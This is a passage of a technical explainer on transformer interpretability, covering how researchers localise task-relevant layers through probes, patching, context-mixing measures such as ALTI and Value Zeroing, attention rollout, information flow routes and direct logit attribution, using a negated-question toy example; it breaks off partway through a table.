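# Tracking How Context Moves Through a Language Model's Layers to Find Those a Task Uses

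## What does it mean for a layer to be involved in a task?

A large language model generates text one small piece at a time, and it predicts each piece by passing the text so far through a stack of layers. The layers share one design, but each has its own learned weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 of them. Localisation means trying to identify which layers a model uses for a given task, such as recalling a capital city or taking account of the word "not". Researchers do this to understand how a model arrives at an answer, to monitor the model, since a detector that reads its internal state has to read from some layer, and to edit it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys a large body of work that first finds the component responsible for a behaviour and then changes it.

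Negated questions are a good test case. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city but Madrid is a correct answer. When a model had answered a question correctly without the "not", it repeated that answer with the "not" 37 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the model. In the other cases the answer changed, for instance to "Paris", so information from the "not" must have reached the place where the model forms its answer.

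### From text to scores

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose each word of the question is one token and the question mark is another, so there are eight positions, with "not" at the third and "?" at the eighth. (Chat models append a few formatting tokens, so the last position is actually one of those, but we can treat "?" as the last.) The model then looks up a vector for each token in a table of embeddings. Each vector is a list of numbers, 768 in a small model such as GPT-2 small and several thousand in a large one.

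From then on the model keeps one vector per position and updates it layer by layer. The vector at one position after one layer is the hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update in layer l as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step:

hₗ′ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = hₗ′ + MLPₗ(hₗ′)

In each layer, the attention step comes first, and the feed-forward step, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on its result. Each step adds its output to the vector at a token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running sum the residual stream. After any layer, it equals the token's embedding plus everything the attention and MLP steps have added at that position so far.

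Attention is the step that connects positions. Each attention step consists of several heads working in parallel. At a given position, a head computes a "query" from the hidden state there and a "key" from the hidden state at every position up to and including that one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets, and the weights sum to one. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the head then adds the following to the stream at position i:

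Σ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W, summed over all positions j ≤ i

Here xⱼ is the hidden state at position j, the weights aᵢⱼ determine which positions the head reads from, and W is the head's matrix, which determines what it copies from them.

An MLP step takes the vector at one position, projects it into a wider space (four times as wide in GPT-2), applies a nonlinear function to each number and projects the result back. It uses the same weights at every position but does not sum over positions, so its output at "?" depends only on the vector at "?".

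After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the last position by an unembedding matrix, which gives one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Because the hidden state is a sum and the multiplication is linear, the score for "Madrid" is also a sum, with one term for each head, one for each MLP step and one for the original embedding.

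### Where "not" has to go

The model computes the scores from the eighth position alone, but "not" is at the third. The embedding of "?" contains no information about "not", and an MLP step can't bring that information from another position. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding. It can only guess the next token from the current one, so it would make the same guess after every question mark.

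So for "not" to change the answer, a chain of attention edges has to lead from the third position to the eighth. The chain may be a single edge, or it may pass through another word, as when "capital" reads from "not" in one layer and "?" reads from "capital" in a later one. An indirect path takes at least two layers because attention reads the previous layer's hidden states, as the first equation shows. Edges run only from earlier positions to later ones, so the hidden states at "What" and "is" are the same whether or not "not" follows. In the models that Yoon and colleagues traced, most of the effect passes through other words of the question.

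A vector at "?" can encode "this question contains a negation" without changing the scores. They change only when some step converts that information into fewer points for "Madrid" or more for "Paris". In the usual design, this can happen in the same layer where the information from "not" arrives, because the MLP step works on what attention has just added. Oskin (2026) points out in *Through the Looking Glass* that models in the GPT-NeoX family, which includes the much-studied Pythia models, compute both steps from the same input, so what attention adds first reaches an MLP step in the next layer.

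According to Elhage and colleagues, information that a layer adds to the residual stream persists unless a later layer deletes it. How much of it persists depends on where it was added. In the twelve-layer model that Oskin studied, a vector added before the second layer keeps about a tenth of its direction by the time the model computes its scores, and one added in the last third keeps up to eight tenths. Models with mHC (manifold-constrained hyper-connections) run four residual streams side by side, and *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) reports that the dominant stream changes several times across the layers. The hidden state after a layer is then four vectors, so researchers need to specify which of them they read.

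### Five meanings of "involved"

Which layers count as involved in a task depends heavily on what "involved" means, as a toy example shows. The model in this example has three layers, numbered from 1, and we look only at the last position.

- Layer 1's attention step reads from "not" and adds a mark for negation.
- Layer 2's attention step reads from "Spain", whose hidden state by then also reflects "capital". It adds a mark for "asks for a capital" and gives "Madrid" 2 points.
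- Layer 3's MLP step gives "Paris" 3 points if both marks are there. Otherwise it adds nothing.

"Paris" wins by 3 to 2. If the question has "now" instead of "not", the first mark is missing and "Madrid" wins by 2 to 0. An experimenter also needs a second question for comparison, such as "What is now the currency of Spain?" For that question, layer 2 gives 2 points to "euro" and adds no capital mark, and the toy model answers "euro".

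Which layer is involved in handling "not"?

| Meaning | Test at the last position | Layers (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | A classifier can read "not" from the hidden state after this layer | 1, 2, 3 |
| Arrival | This layer's attention step brings "not" in from another position | 1 |
| Transformation | This layer turns "not" into a change of score | 3 |
| Necessity | "Paris" loses if this layer's output comes from the currency question instead | 1, 2, 3 |
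| Sufficiency | On the currency question, this layer's output from the "not" question brings "Paris" back by itself | 3 |

The last two rows show what happens when one layer's output is swapped between the two questions. One row shows the "not" question with one layer's output replaced by its output from the currency question. Replacing layer 1's output removes the negation mark, so layer 3 adds nothing and "Madrid" wins. Replacing layer 2's output makes "euro" win, and replacing layer 3's makes "Madrid" win again. The answer "Paris" therefore depends on all three layers. The other row shows the currency question with one layer's output taken from the "not" question. Layer 1's output supplies a negation mark but no capital mark, so the answer stays "euro". Layer 2's output changes the answer to "Madrid". Only layer 3's output changes it to "Paris", because its 3 points for "Paris" beat the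 2 for "euro".

Layer 2 never touches "not", yet a classifier finds "not" after it because layer 1's mark is still in the sum. Suppose the experimenter copies the whole hidden state at the last position into the currency run, rather than just one layer's output. This changes nothing if done after layer 1, because layer 2 then reads about currency, but it restores "Paris" if done after layer 2. Someone who ran only this experiment could easily conclude that the toy model handles negation in layer 2. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) includes a warning that a restored state already contains the clean run's output from every layer below it. (Activation patching means copying internal states between runs.) The paper has a similar toy example, in which a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron one layer up needs both words to produce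 "Prize".

Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. Some layers in the toy model are necessary but not sufficient. Conversely, if two heads both bring "not" to the last position and either one is enough, restoring one is sufficient, but neither is necessary because the model still works when one is removed. The results also depend on the comparison question. If that question is "What is now the capital of Spain?", only "not" differs between the runs. Layer 2 then no longer counts as necessary, because it adds the same thing in both runs, and layer 1's output becomes sufficient, even though the model is unchanged.

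Presence is the weakest of the five. In the toy model, the negation mark is still readable after layer 3, but erasing it there would change nothing because the points for "Paris" are already in the sum. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found something similar in real networks. They trained transformers with two layers and one head on strings of nested brackets, where the right closing bracket depends on which opening bracket is still unmatched. A probe (a small model fitted to hidden states) could decode the nesting depth, but removing the directions it used did not lower accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the single attention edge in the second layer that carries information from an opening bracket to its closing partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared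 with 0.014 for a random edge. Restoring the clean state gave full recovery when done just after that attention step, but none when done just before it.

Here the tests for necessity and sufficiency identify the same step, but the presence of information doesn't show which step that is. Nesting depth still has some role, since Sharma and colleagues found, when they intervened on queries and keys instead, that it helps determine where the second layer attends. The models are also tiny, and a single lookup solves their task. In a task that combines many pieces of information, the tests might not single out one step so clearly.

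Larger models also show this gap. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) studies Chameleon-7B, a 32-layer model for images and text. It reports that a probe on the full hidden state succeeds at every layer, so the probe's accuracy doesn't distinguish the layers, but an intervention along one vision–language direction has its largest effect at layer 5, counting from 0. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) shows that in Qwen3 14B, a concept's category is often readable along directions that only weakly control which word the model predicts. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) places arrival and transformation at different depths. Attention in early layers moves "not" to the end of the phrase it negates, and MLP steps in late layers promote the fitting answer.

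### Attribution and intervention

Two kinds of evidence bear on these five meanings. Attribution divides the result of a model's ordinary run among the parts that produced it. Intervention changes a state or an edge during the run and measures the effect on the output.

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, argue for attribution. They treat the model as a graph of hidden states joined by attention edges and MLP steps, score every edge from a single run, and keep those above a threshold. This took about a hundredth of the time that an automated search by patching needs. It also requires no comparison question, so it can find parts that matter to a prediction whatever the task, such as a head that always reads from the previous word. Patching between "not" and "now" would tend to miss this head because the head does much the same thing in both runs.

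In the toy model, layer 3 added all 3 of the points for "Paris", so splitting the score directly gives layer 3 all the credit and layers 1 and 2 none. Crediting the earlier layers requires tracing the score back through the MLP step. The 3 points appeared because two marks were both present, and there is no single correct way to divide the points between them, so an attribution method needs its own rule for such cases. Intervention doesn't need that rule, but it does require choosing what to put in place of the state it removes, and the two comparison questions above showed how much that choice can affect the result.

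Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain which claims each kind of evidence supports, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's states, refusal is decodable there, but this doesn't show that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer could produce both the readable state and the refusal. Attribution is better evidence than correlation alone because it follows the sums the model computed, and it suits questions about how information arrives and is transformed. However, it describes only the run that took place. Testing whether a layer is necessary or sufficient requires an intervention, because those are claims about what would happen if something were different. Even then, Joshi and colleagues allow only the conclusion that intervening at this layer alters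 the behaviour under the conditions tested, not that *the* mechanism has been found.

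## How much context does one layer add to a token?

Information from other words enters a token's hidden state only through attention. To find the layers where context arrives, researchers measure context mixing, which is how much of a token's new hidden state comes from other positions rather than from the token itself. For one well-studied model, published estimates range from 19 to 97 percent, depending on what the measure counts.

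A small example shows the differences. Suppose every vector has only two numbers, and one attention head at the "?" of "What is not the capital of Spain?" gives a weight of 0.1 to "not", 0.5 to "Spain", 0.4 to "?" and 0 to the other words. Its matrix turns the hidden states at those three positions into (0, 10), (2, 0) and (2.5, 0). Multiplying by the weights gives (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 0). The residual stream at "?" already holds (2, 0), and adding the head's (1, 0) from "?" makes the token's own part (3, 0). Adding the vectors from "not" and "Spain" gives the new state, (4, 1).

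### Attention weights

The simplest measure is the attention weight, but it leaves out the size of the vector it multiplies. By weight, 0.6 of the head's attention goes to context, and "Spain" counts five times as much as "not", even though both words add a vector of length 1.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) found that this matters a lot in BERT-base, a 12-layer masked language model. BERT learns by filling in blanked-out words, and each position can read from words on both sides. Many of its heads put most of their weight on a separator token that only marks where a passage ends. Across 992 Wikipedia sequences, the vectors coming from this token tended to be short where its weights were large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it added very little. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was close to zero. BERT also plays down very common words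 by giving them shorter vectors, while hardly changing their weights.

Decoder models, which predict the next token and read only backwards, do something similar with the first token, which is usually a marker for the start of the text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers, 78 percent of heads put more than 0.8 of their weight on the first token on average. In the 32-layer 8B model, 46 percent do. The paper also examines one head in the first of Gemma 7B's 28 layers. This head attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker. The marker's vector is the shortest in the sequence, so when the head puts a large weight on it, the head adds little to the token.

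How much context a layer adds to a token depends partly on the token's position, regardless of its meaning. The first position can attend only to itself, so its attention output includes nothing from other tokens. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) forced the sixteenth position to attend only to itself as well. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share of heads giving that position more than 0.3 of their attention weight on average rose from 0.001 to 0.74. The share rose in all five models they tried, though only to 0.15 in Mistral-7B-v0.3.

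A more basic problem is that a map of a head's attention weights can be just one of many that fit the head's output. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that infinitely many sets of weights generally give exactly the same output when a text has more tokens than the head's vectors have numbers (64 in BERT-base).

### The length of the vectors

Norm-based analysis measures what the head adds. The head's output at position i contains one weighted vector, aᵢⱼ xⱼ W, for each position j. Kobayashi and colleagues measure token j's contribution by the length, or norm, of that vector.

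That still leaves out the residual stream, which carries the token's old state forward. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, added it, along with the normalisation that BERT applies to the sum. Normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its spread and rescales each number by a learned factor. Once the spread is fixed at the value from the actual run, this splits exactly into one piece per input token. They group the pieces into two vectors, one for all the other tokens and one for the token itself, and define the context-mixing ratio:

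r = ‖context‖ / (‖context‖ + ‖own‖)

The example leaves out normalisation. The context vectors add up to (1, 1), which has length 1.41, and the token's own vector has length 3. The ratio is 1.41 / (1.41 + 3), or about 0.32.

For BERT-base and its relative RoBERTa-base, also with 12 layers, each added component changes the average a good deal:

| What the measure includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
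|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Vector lengths, attention only | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with the residual assumed to count for half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Vector lengths, with the residual | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Vector lengths, with the residual and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

These are averages over every token and layer in the same Wikipedia data. The residual makes by far the largest difference. The low figures make sense because most input words are intact during training, and the model only has to reproduce them. Blanked-out tokens, which the model has to fill in from context, take in more context in the middle and later layers. Depth also seems to matter, since a model with fewer layers has fewer chances to mix. The ratio is 37 percent in the two-layer BERT-tiny and 15 percent in the 24-layer BERT-large.

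After the first layer, a token's "own" vector already contains context from the layers below, so a ratio of 19 percent doesn't mean that the other 81 percent of the new state is about the word at that position. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) makes this objection and argues that the residual dominates the ratio for that reason. The objection is fair if the ratio is meant to describe the whole state, but the ratio still measures how much context this layer adds.

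### Closeness to the sum

A vector's length doesn't depend on its direction. If "Spain" had added (−1, 0) instead of (1, 0), it would have cancelled part of the token's own vector, but the mixing ratio would still be 0.32. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) raise this problem in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*. They also point out that a few dimensions of the hidden state often hold extremely large values, which dominate the usual length because it squares every number.

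Their measure, ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), scores each incoming vector by how close it lies to the final sum. Write Tⱼ for the vector from token j, with the residual included in the token's own vector, and y for the output. Distances are Manhattan distances, which add up the absolute differences and square nothing:

dⱼ = ‖y − Tⱼ‖₁

cⱼ = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − dⱼ) / Σₖ max(0, ‖y‖₁ − dₖ)

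In the example, y is (4, 1), so ‖y‖₁ is 5. The token's own vector (3, 0) is at distance 2 and scores 3. Each context vector is at distance 4 and scores 1. Dividing by the total of 5 gives 0.6 for the token itself and 0.4 for the context, compared with 0.32 for the context under the mixing ratio. Neither 0.4 nor 0.32 is the true value, since the two methods define distance differently, and the mixing ratio measures the sum of the context vectors while ALTI scores each one separately.

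ALTI can miss a layer that uses context to erase something. If "Spain" adds (−1, 0) and the output is (2, 1), the distance between those two vectors is greater than the output's length. The formula then gives "Spain" a score of zero, although it changed the result as much as before.

### Removing one token's vector

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* introduces Value Zeroing, which measures a token's contribution by setting its value vectors to zero instead of dividing up the sum. A value vector is what a head passes on from a position, before the attention weight scales it. The method zeroes one token's value vector in every head of a layer, recomputes the layer's output at another position, and measures the cosine distance between the original and new outputs. It doesn't change the queries and keys, so the attention pattern stays the same. Deleting the token from the layer's input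 would change the pattern too, and the two effects would be hard to separate. Because the method compares outputs of the whole layer, it includes the MLP step, which the measures above omit.

In the example, without an MLP step, removing "not" turns (4, 1) into (4, 0), a cosine distance of 0.030. Removing "Spain" gives (3, 1), which points almost the same way as before, at a distance of 0.003. The four measures therefore rank the same words quite differently:

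| Measure | "not" | "Spain" | "?" itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Length of the added vector | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| ALTI | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.030 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The last entry is small because Value Zeroing removes only what the head reads from "?" and keeps the residual. "Spain" scores low because it pushes the state further in a direction the state already had. Giving such a push a low score is defensible because later steps normalise the state and lose most of its overall length.

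The 2023 paper tested the method on sentences in which a single cue word determines the verb form. In "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", only "pictures" shows that the missing word is "do" rather than "does". Raw attention weights identified the cue words in BERT worse than random numbers did, and Value Zeroing identified them best. Across layers, Value Zeroing's scores also correlated with how well a probe could read singular or plural from the blank's hidden state (0.65, compared with 0.12 for vector lengths that include the residual connection and normalisation).

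That correlation is weaker support than it looks, because a probe tests whether information is present at a layer, while Value Zeroing is meant to measure how much arrives there. A good measure of arrival should be high at the layers where the probe's success jumps. There is some evidence that Value Zeroing meets this test too. In a BERT fine-tuned on the task, the probe improved sharply at layers 4 and 9 of 12, and Value Zeroing also scored the cue words higher at those layers.

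Value Zeroing has features of both attribution and intervention. It perturbs the layer, so it doesn't describe the model's ordinary run. But it measures the change in a hidden state rather than in the model's answer, so it doesn't test whether the task depends on that layer.

### How much of the original word is left

Brunner and colleagues asked a slightly different question: how much does a hidden state still depend on the word that the model originally read at that position? Their method, Hidden Token Attribution, uses gradients, which give the effect of a very small change in the input. For the hidden state eⱼ after some layer and the input embedding xᵢ, the share of token i is

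cᵢⱼ = ‖∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼ/∂xₖ‖

They ran BERT-base on 408 pairs of news sentences, averaging 58 tokens per pair. A token's own word had a median share of 30.6 percent after layer 1, 14.4 percent after layer 6 and 10.7 percent after layer 12. This was still usually the largest single share, and even in the last two layers, another token had a larger one in only about 30 percent of cases.

This looks hard to reconcile with a mixing ratio of 19 percent. One reason for the gap is that "own" means the original word here but the current hidden state in the mixing ratio, so small additions of context compound over the layers. (The next section covers how to combine scores over layers.) But that can't explain the gap at layer 1, where the original word and the current hidden state are the same. Context's share is already about 69 percent after that layer, while the highest mixing ratio that Kobayashi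 and colleagues found in BERT-base was 61 percent.

The formulas explain at least part of the difference. Hidden Token Attribution adds up the separate shares of about 57 other tokens, which at a little over 1 percent each total more than two thirds. The mixing ratio first adds the tokens' vectors, so many of them can cancel. Gradients also reflect changes in the attention weights, which norm-based analysis holds fixed. A state can be sensitive to many words without containing much from any of them. Brunner and colleagues could recover the original word from 93 percent of the final hidden states with a simple linear map.

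### The MLP step changes the mixture

An MLP step reads from only one position, but the vector it receives is already a mixture of contributions from different tokens, and the step can amplify some of these and suppress others. In the example, a neuron that responds only to the second number of (4, 1) responds only to "not". If that neuron writes a large vector to the residual stream, the contribution of "not" grows, even though no new information has come in from other positions.

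The MLP's activation function is nonlinear, so its output can't be divided directly into contributions from each input token. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers Through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) divides it using integrated gradients, which add up the effect of each input as all of them go from zero to their actual values. The resulting parts sum exactly to the output. The paper then compares the maps of token-to-token contributions before and after the MLP, scoring the change as 1 minus their rank correlation.

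The average change was 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2 small, which both have 12 layers. In BERT, it was largest in layer 3 and layers 9 to 11. The token pairs with the largest gains often formed a single word or phrase, such as "soap" and "opera", or "begin" and "ning". The surrounding residual and normalisation steps then weakened the effect, so a measurement taken right after the MLP overstates what the layer passes on. Still, a method that stops at the attention step will give inaccurate results for some layers, by amounts that vary between layers.

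### Measurements on decoder models

The 16 to 19 percent figures come from masked models and don't apply to decoders. BERT normalises the stream after every addition. Most current decoders normalise only the input to each step and let the stream grow, so an attention output of constant size makes up a smaller share of the stream in later layers.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured how much each step adds to the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, by dividing the length of the step's output by the length of the stream. On ten maths word problems, this ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, most of all for attention, and grew again in the last few layers. Attention's output includes what heads read from the token's own position and from the start marker, so the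 ratio measures how much attention adds, not how much of that is context.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) puts the end of broad mixing much earlier. It measures mixing by the entropy of the attention weights, which is high when a head spreads its weight over many tokens. In decoders with 410 million to 120 billion parameters, the paper describes broad mixing in at most the first fifth of the layers. Heads then attend to the start marker until about 85 percent of the way up the layers, and to nearby tokens after that.

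The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention, not how much information it adds to the token. A head that puts all its weight on "not" has an entropy of zero, yet it may be the most important head in the model for a negated question. A layer with a low mixing score could therefore still be the one where information from the relevant word reaches the token.

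MLP steps affect mixing in decoders too. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first MLP step's output at the start marker in LLaMA3 8B (32 layers), heads no longer attended to that marker in any later layer. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports that, at the layer where it locates a bottleneck in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, attention lowers the ratio of cross-token to same-token terms by 4.0 percent and the MLP step raises it by 2.5 percent. The directions were the same in all six combinations of model and dataset. The ratio is based on how hidden states vary together, so a fall doesn't mean that attention brought in less context. Still, one can't assume that attention always makes tokens more alike or that MLP steps leave the relation between them unchanged.

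### Context the task does not need

A layer can mix in a lot of context that is irrelevant to the task. Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024), in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, applied Value Zeroing to short biographies in which several words reveal a person's gender and the model has to supply the next "he" or "she". In GPT-2, the later cues contributed most to the state that predicts the pronoun, starting in the early layers and peaking near the last, while in BERT the first cues contributed most. Amirzadeh and colleagues note that Value Zeroing doesn't show whether the model uses this information to predict the pronoun, so they tested that separately with patching.

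The two-number example has the same gap. Half of the context that ALTI finds at "?" comes from "Spain", which doesn't indicate whether the question contains a negation. If "now" replaced "not" and added (0, −1) instead of (0, 1), with the same attention weights, the new state would be (4, −1) and the right answer would be Madrid again. The mixing ratio would still be 0.32, and every number in the table of four measures would stay the same.

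## How is the flow of information followed across many layers?

The measures in the last section score one layer at a time, so none shows a whole route, such as the one from "not" through "capital" to "?". Researchers follow such routes by joining the scores of successive layers into paths. The result depends heavily on how they score each step.

### Attention rollout

The simplest method is attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. It treats attention weights as shares of information. Suppose "?" gives "capital" a weight of 0.4 in layer 2, and "capital" gives "not" a weight of 0.6 in layer 1. Rollout halves both weights, because it assumes that the residual stream supplies half of every new state. The path from "not" to "?" then carries 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06. If several paths connect the two words, rollout adds them up. Matrix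 multiplication does this for all positions at once. With Wₗ for layer l's attention weights, averaged over heads, and I for the identity matrix:

Aₗ = 0.5 Wₗ + 0.5 I

Rₗ = Aₗ Aₗ₋₁ … A₁

Each row of Rₗ gives the shares of the input words in one position's hidden state after layer l.

Rollout assumes that half of each new state comes from attention, and its results depend on this figure. Suppose a text has two tokens, and the second puts all its attention on the first in every layer. If r is the share of each new state that comes from attention, the second token keeps 1 − r of its old content in each layer. After n layers, the first token therefore accounts for 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ of the second token's state. After two layers, that is 0.75 if r is 0.5, but 0.36 if r is 0.2, which is close to the 19 percent that Kobayashi and colleagues measured in BERT-base.

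The choice of r also changes how much rollout attributes to each layer. At r = 0.5, the first three layers add 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to the first token's share. At r = 0.2, they add 0.2, 0.16 and 0.128. Every layer in this example does the same thing, but rollout at r = 0.5 makes it look as if most of the information arrives in the first one or two.

Rollout also favours early tokens in decoders. The first token can attend only to itself, so it keeps its whole share of the score, while every other token loses a little of its share to the first in each layer. With enough layers, the first token gets nearly all of the score, whatever the text. Abnar and Zuidema warned of this bias and advised correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to. The large weights that many heads put on the start marker make the bias worse.

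Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer encoder they had trained to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each input word in turn with an "unknown" token and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. Rollout through all six layers had a rank correlation of 0.71 with these changes, compared with 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention weights. The first layer's raw weights reached 0.69, only slightly below rollout. On a sentiment model, rollout's correlation with gradient scores never rose above 0.13.

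Rollout performed poorly on a decoder. *AtMan* (2023) adapted it to a generative model and tested it on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. Rollout's mean average precision was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method, which manipulates attention and measures the effect on the output. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) seems right to use rollout only to describe how attention spreads information, without equating this with how the hidden states actually change.

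Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, a variant that treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the maximum flow between two positions. A path then carries as much as its narrowest edge allows, rather than the product of its edges. Over all six layers, attention flow correlated with the word-replacement test about as well as rollout did, and it did better in the middle layers, but the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the text's length. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes a recent method, FlowTracer, that also assigns capacities to attention edges and requires the flow into a token to match the flow out.

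### Replacing the assumed shares

ALTI keeps rollout's multiplication but replaces the matrices. Instead of halved attention weights, it uses the scores from the last section, which measure how close each incoming vector lies to the sum. The residual's share is therefore different for each token and layer. With Cₗ for layer l's matrix of scores, the shares after that layer are

Rₗ = Cₗ Cₗ₋₁ … C₁

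ALTI did much better than rollout when Ferrando and colleagues tested both on BERT with short film reviews. They deleted the words that each method ranked highest and measured the drop in the probability of the predicted sentiment. The average drop was 0.317 for ALTI and 0.074 for rollout. Using vector lengths as the scores, with the same multiplication, gave 0.134, compared with 0.300 for a version of ALTI that uses ordinary Euclidean distance. Most of the gain therefore comes from scoring the single steps better.

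Multiplying scores still assumes that each layer passes on a hidden state's contents in proportion. Suppose the state at "Spain" is 80 percent from "Spain" and 20 percent from "capital", and a head copies only the part that encodes "capital". The product would give "Spain" four times as much credit as "capital", although the head copied nothing from "Spain". The products also leave out the changes that the MLP step makes to the mixture.

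### Information Flow Routes

Rollout and ALTI produce a table of shares. The method of Ferrando and Voita, Information Flow Routes, produces a graph of the edges that mattered for one prediction. The full graph has two nodes for each position in each layer, one for the state after the attention step and one for the state after the MLP step. Attention edges enter the first node from the same position and all earlier ones, and a residual edge carries the old state forward. Two edges lead from the first node to the second, one through the MLP step and one around it. The search then runs backwards:

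1. Run the model once on the text and store its internal states.
2. Start from the final state at the last position.
3. Score every edge that enters this node with the ALTI formula.
4. Keep the edges that score above a threshold τ, and drop the rest.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every node at the other end of a kept edge, down to the embeddings.

Each head has its own edge between two positions, and the method adds up the heads' scores. It discards very small ones first.

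The scores for the three-layer toy model from the first section might look like this, with τ set to 0.1. The table leaves out the MLP steps of layers 1 and 2.

| Step | Node | Incoming edges |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 (of 3), MLP | "?" | MLP 0.6, residual 0.4 |
| Layer 3, attention | "?" | "?" 0.95, "Spain" 0.05 |
| Layer 2, attention | "?" | "?" 0.7, "Spain" 0.3 |
| Layer 1, attention | "?" | "?" 0.7, "not" 0.25, "is" 0.05 |
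| Layer 1, attention | "Spain" | "Spain" 0.8, "capital" 0.2 |

The search drops the edge from "Spain" in layer 3, so it never visits the state of "Spain" after layer 2. It keeps the edge from "Spain" in layer 2 and follows it down to "capital". In the pruned graph, context reaches "?" in layers 1 and 2, and layer 3 contributes only through its MLP step.

An edge's score measures its importance to the node it enters, but that node may matter little to the prediction. Multiplying the scores along the path from "capital" gives its share of the final state, 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.95, or about 0.06. This share is below the threshold τ, but "capital" stays in the graph because each edge on its path passes the threshold on its own. The choice of τ therefore affects how many layers appear to be involved. Ferrando and Voita used 0.03 or 0.04 for GPT-2 small and 0.01 for Llama 2.

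To compare layers, they repeat this over many texts and count how often each head has an edge in the graph. For each MLP step, they average the edge's score instead. An MLP step's score tends to be higher than any single head's, partly because the method splits attention into heads but not the MLP step, so the two aren't directly comparable.

On 1,000 sentences of web text, attention and MLP steps were most important in the lower part of the 32-layer Llama 2-7B. Their importance then declined towards the top, except that the last layer's MLP step was again very important. Some of the decline may come from the scoring, because an edge's score is relative to the whole residual stream, which grows with depth in such models. Heads that read mainly from the previous token were nearly always the most important in their layers. Some other heads, near the bottom of the model, joined the pieces of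 words that the tokeniser had split.

The pattern also depends on the token. At the first full stop in a text, nearly every attention and MLP step scored close to zero, except in the first and last few layers. Later tokens treated this position like the start marker, even when the full stop was only part of an abbreviation such as "St."

An average over general text doesn't show where the model carries out a particular task. The heads that mattered most for addition were among the lowest-scoring heads on web text. For addition and subtraction, the importance of the MLP step fell to zero in some layers. Finding where the model handles negation would require computing the routes on negated questions.

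The main practical advantage is speed. Finding the routes took 5 seconds for 50 sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives something. Ferrando and Voita cite a figure of 8 minutes on one GPU for ACDC, an automated search based on activation patching. Patching is slower because it runs the model again for each edge it tests.

### Direct logit attribution

The routes end at the final hidden state, so they are the same whether one wants to explain the score of "Paris" or of "Madrid". Direct logit attribution starts from the scores instead. As the first section explained, a logit is a sum with one term for each component. Taking the difference between two answers removes whatever raises both equally. Write u for an answer's column in the unembedding matrix and d for u(Paris) − u(Madrid). Then

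logit difference = x₀ · d + Σₗ (Attnₗ · d + MLPₗ · d)

where x₀ is the embedding at the last position, and Attnₗ and MLPₗ are what layer l's two steps add there. Most models normalise the final state before this multiplication, so the method fixes the scaling at its value from the actual run. The two terms for a layer add up to its direct contribution. The attention term also splits further, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) sets it out by layer, head and source position.

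In the toy model, these contributions differ sharply from the effect of ablation, which here means replacing a layer's output with zero:

| Layer (of 3) | Direct contribution to "Paris" minus "Madrid" | Change in the difference when ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −3 |
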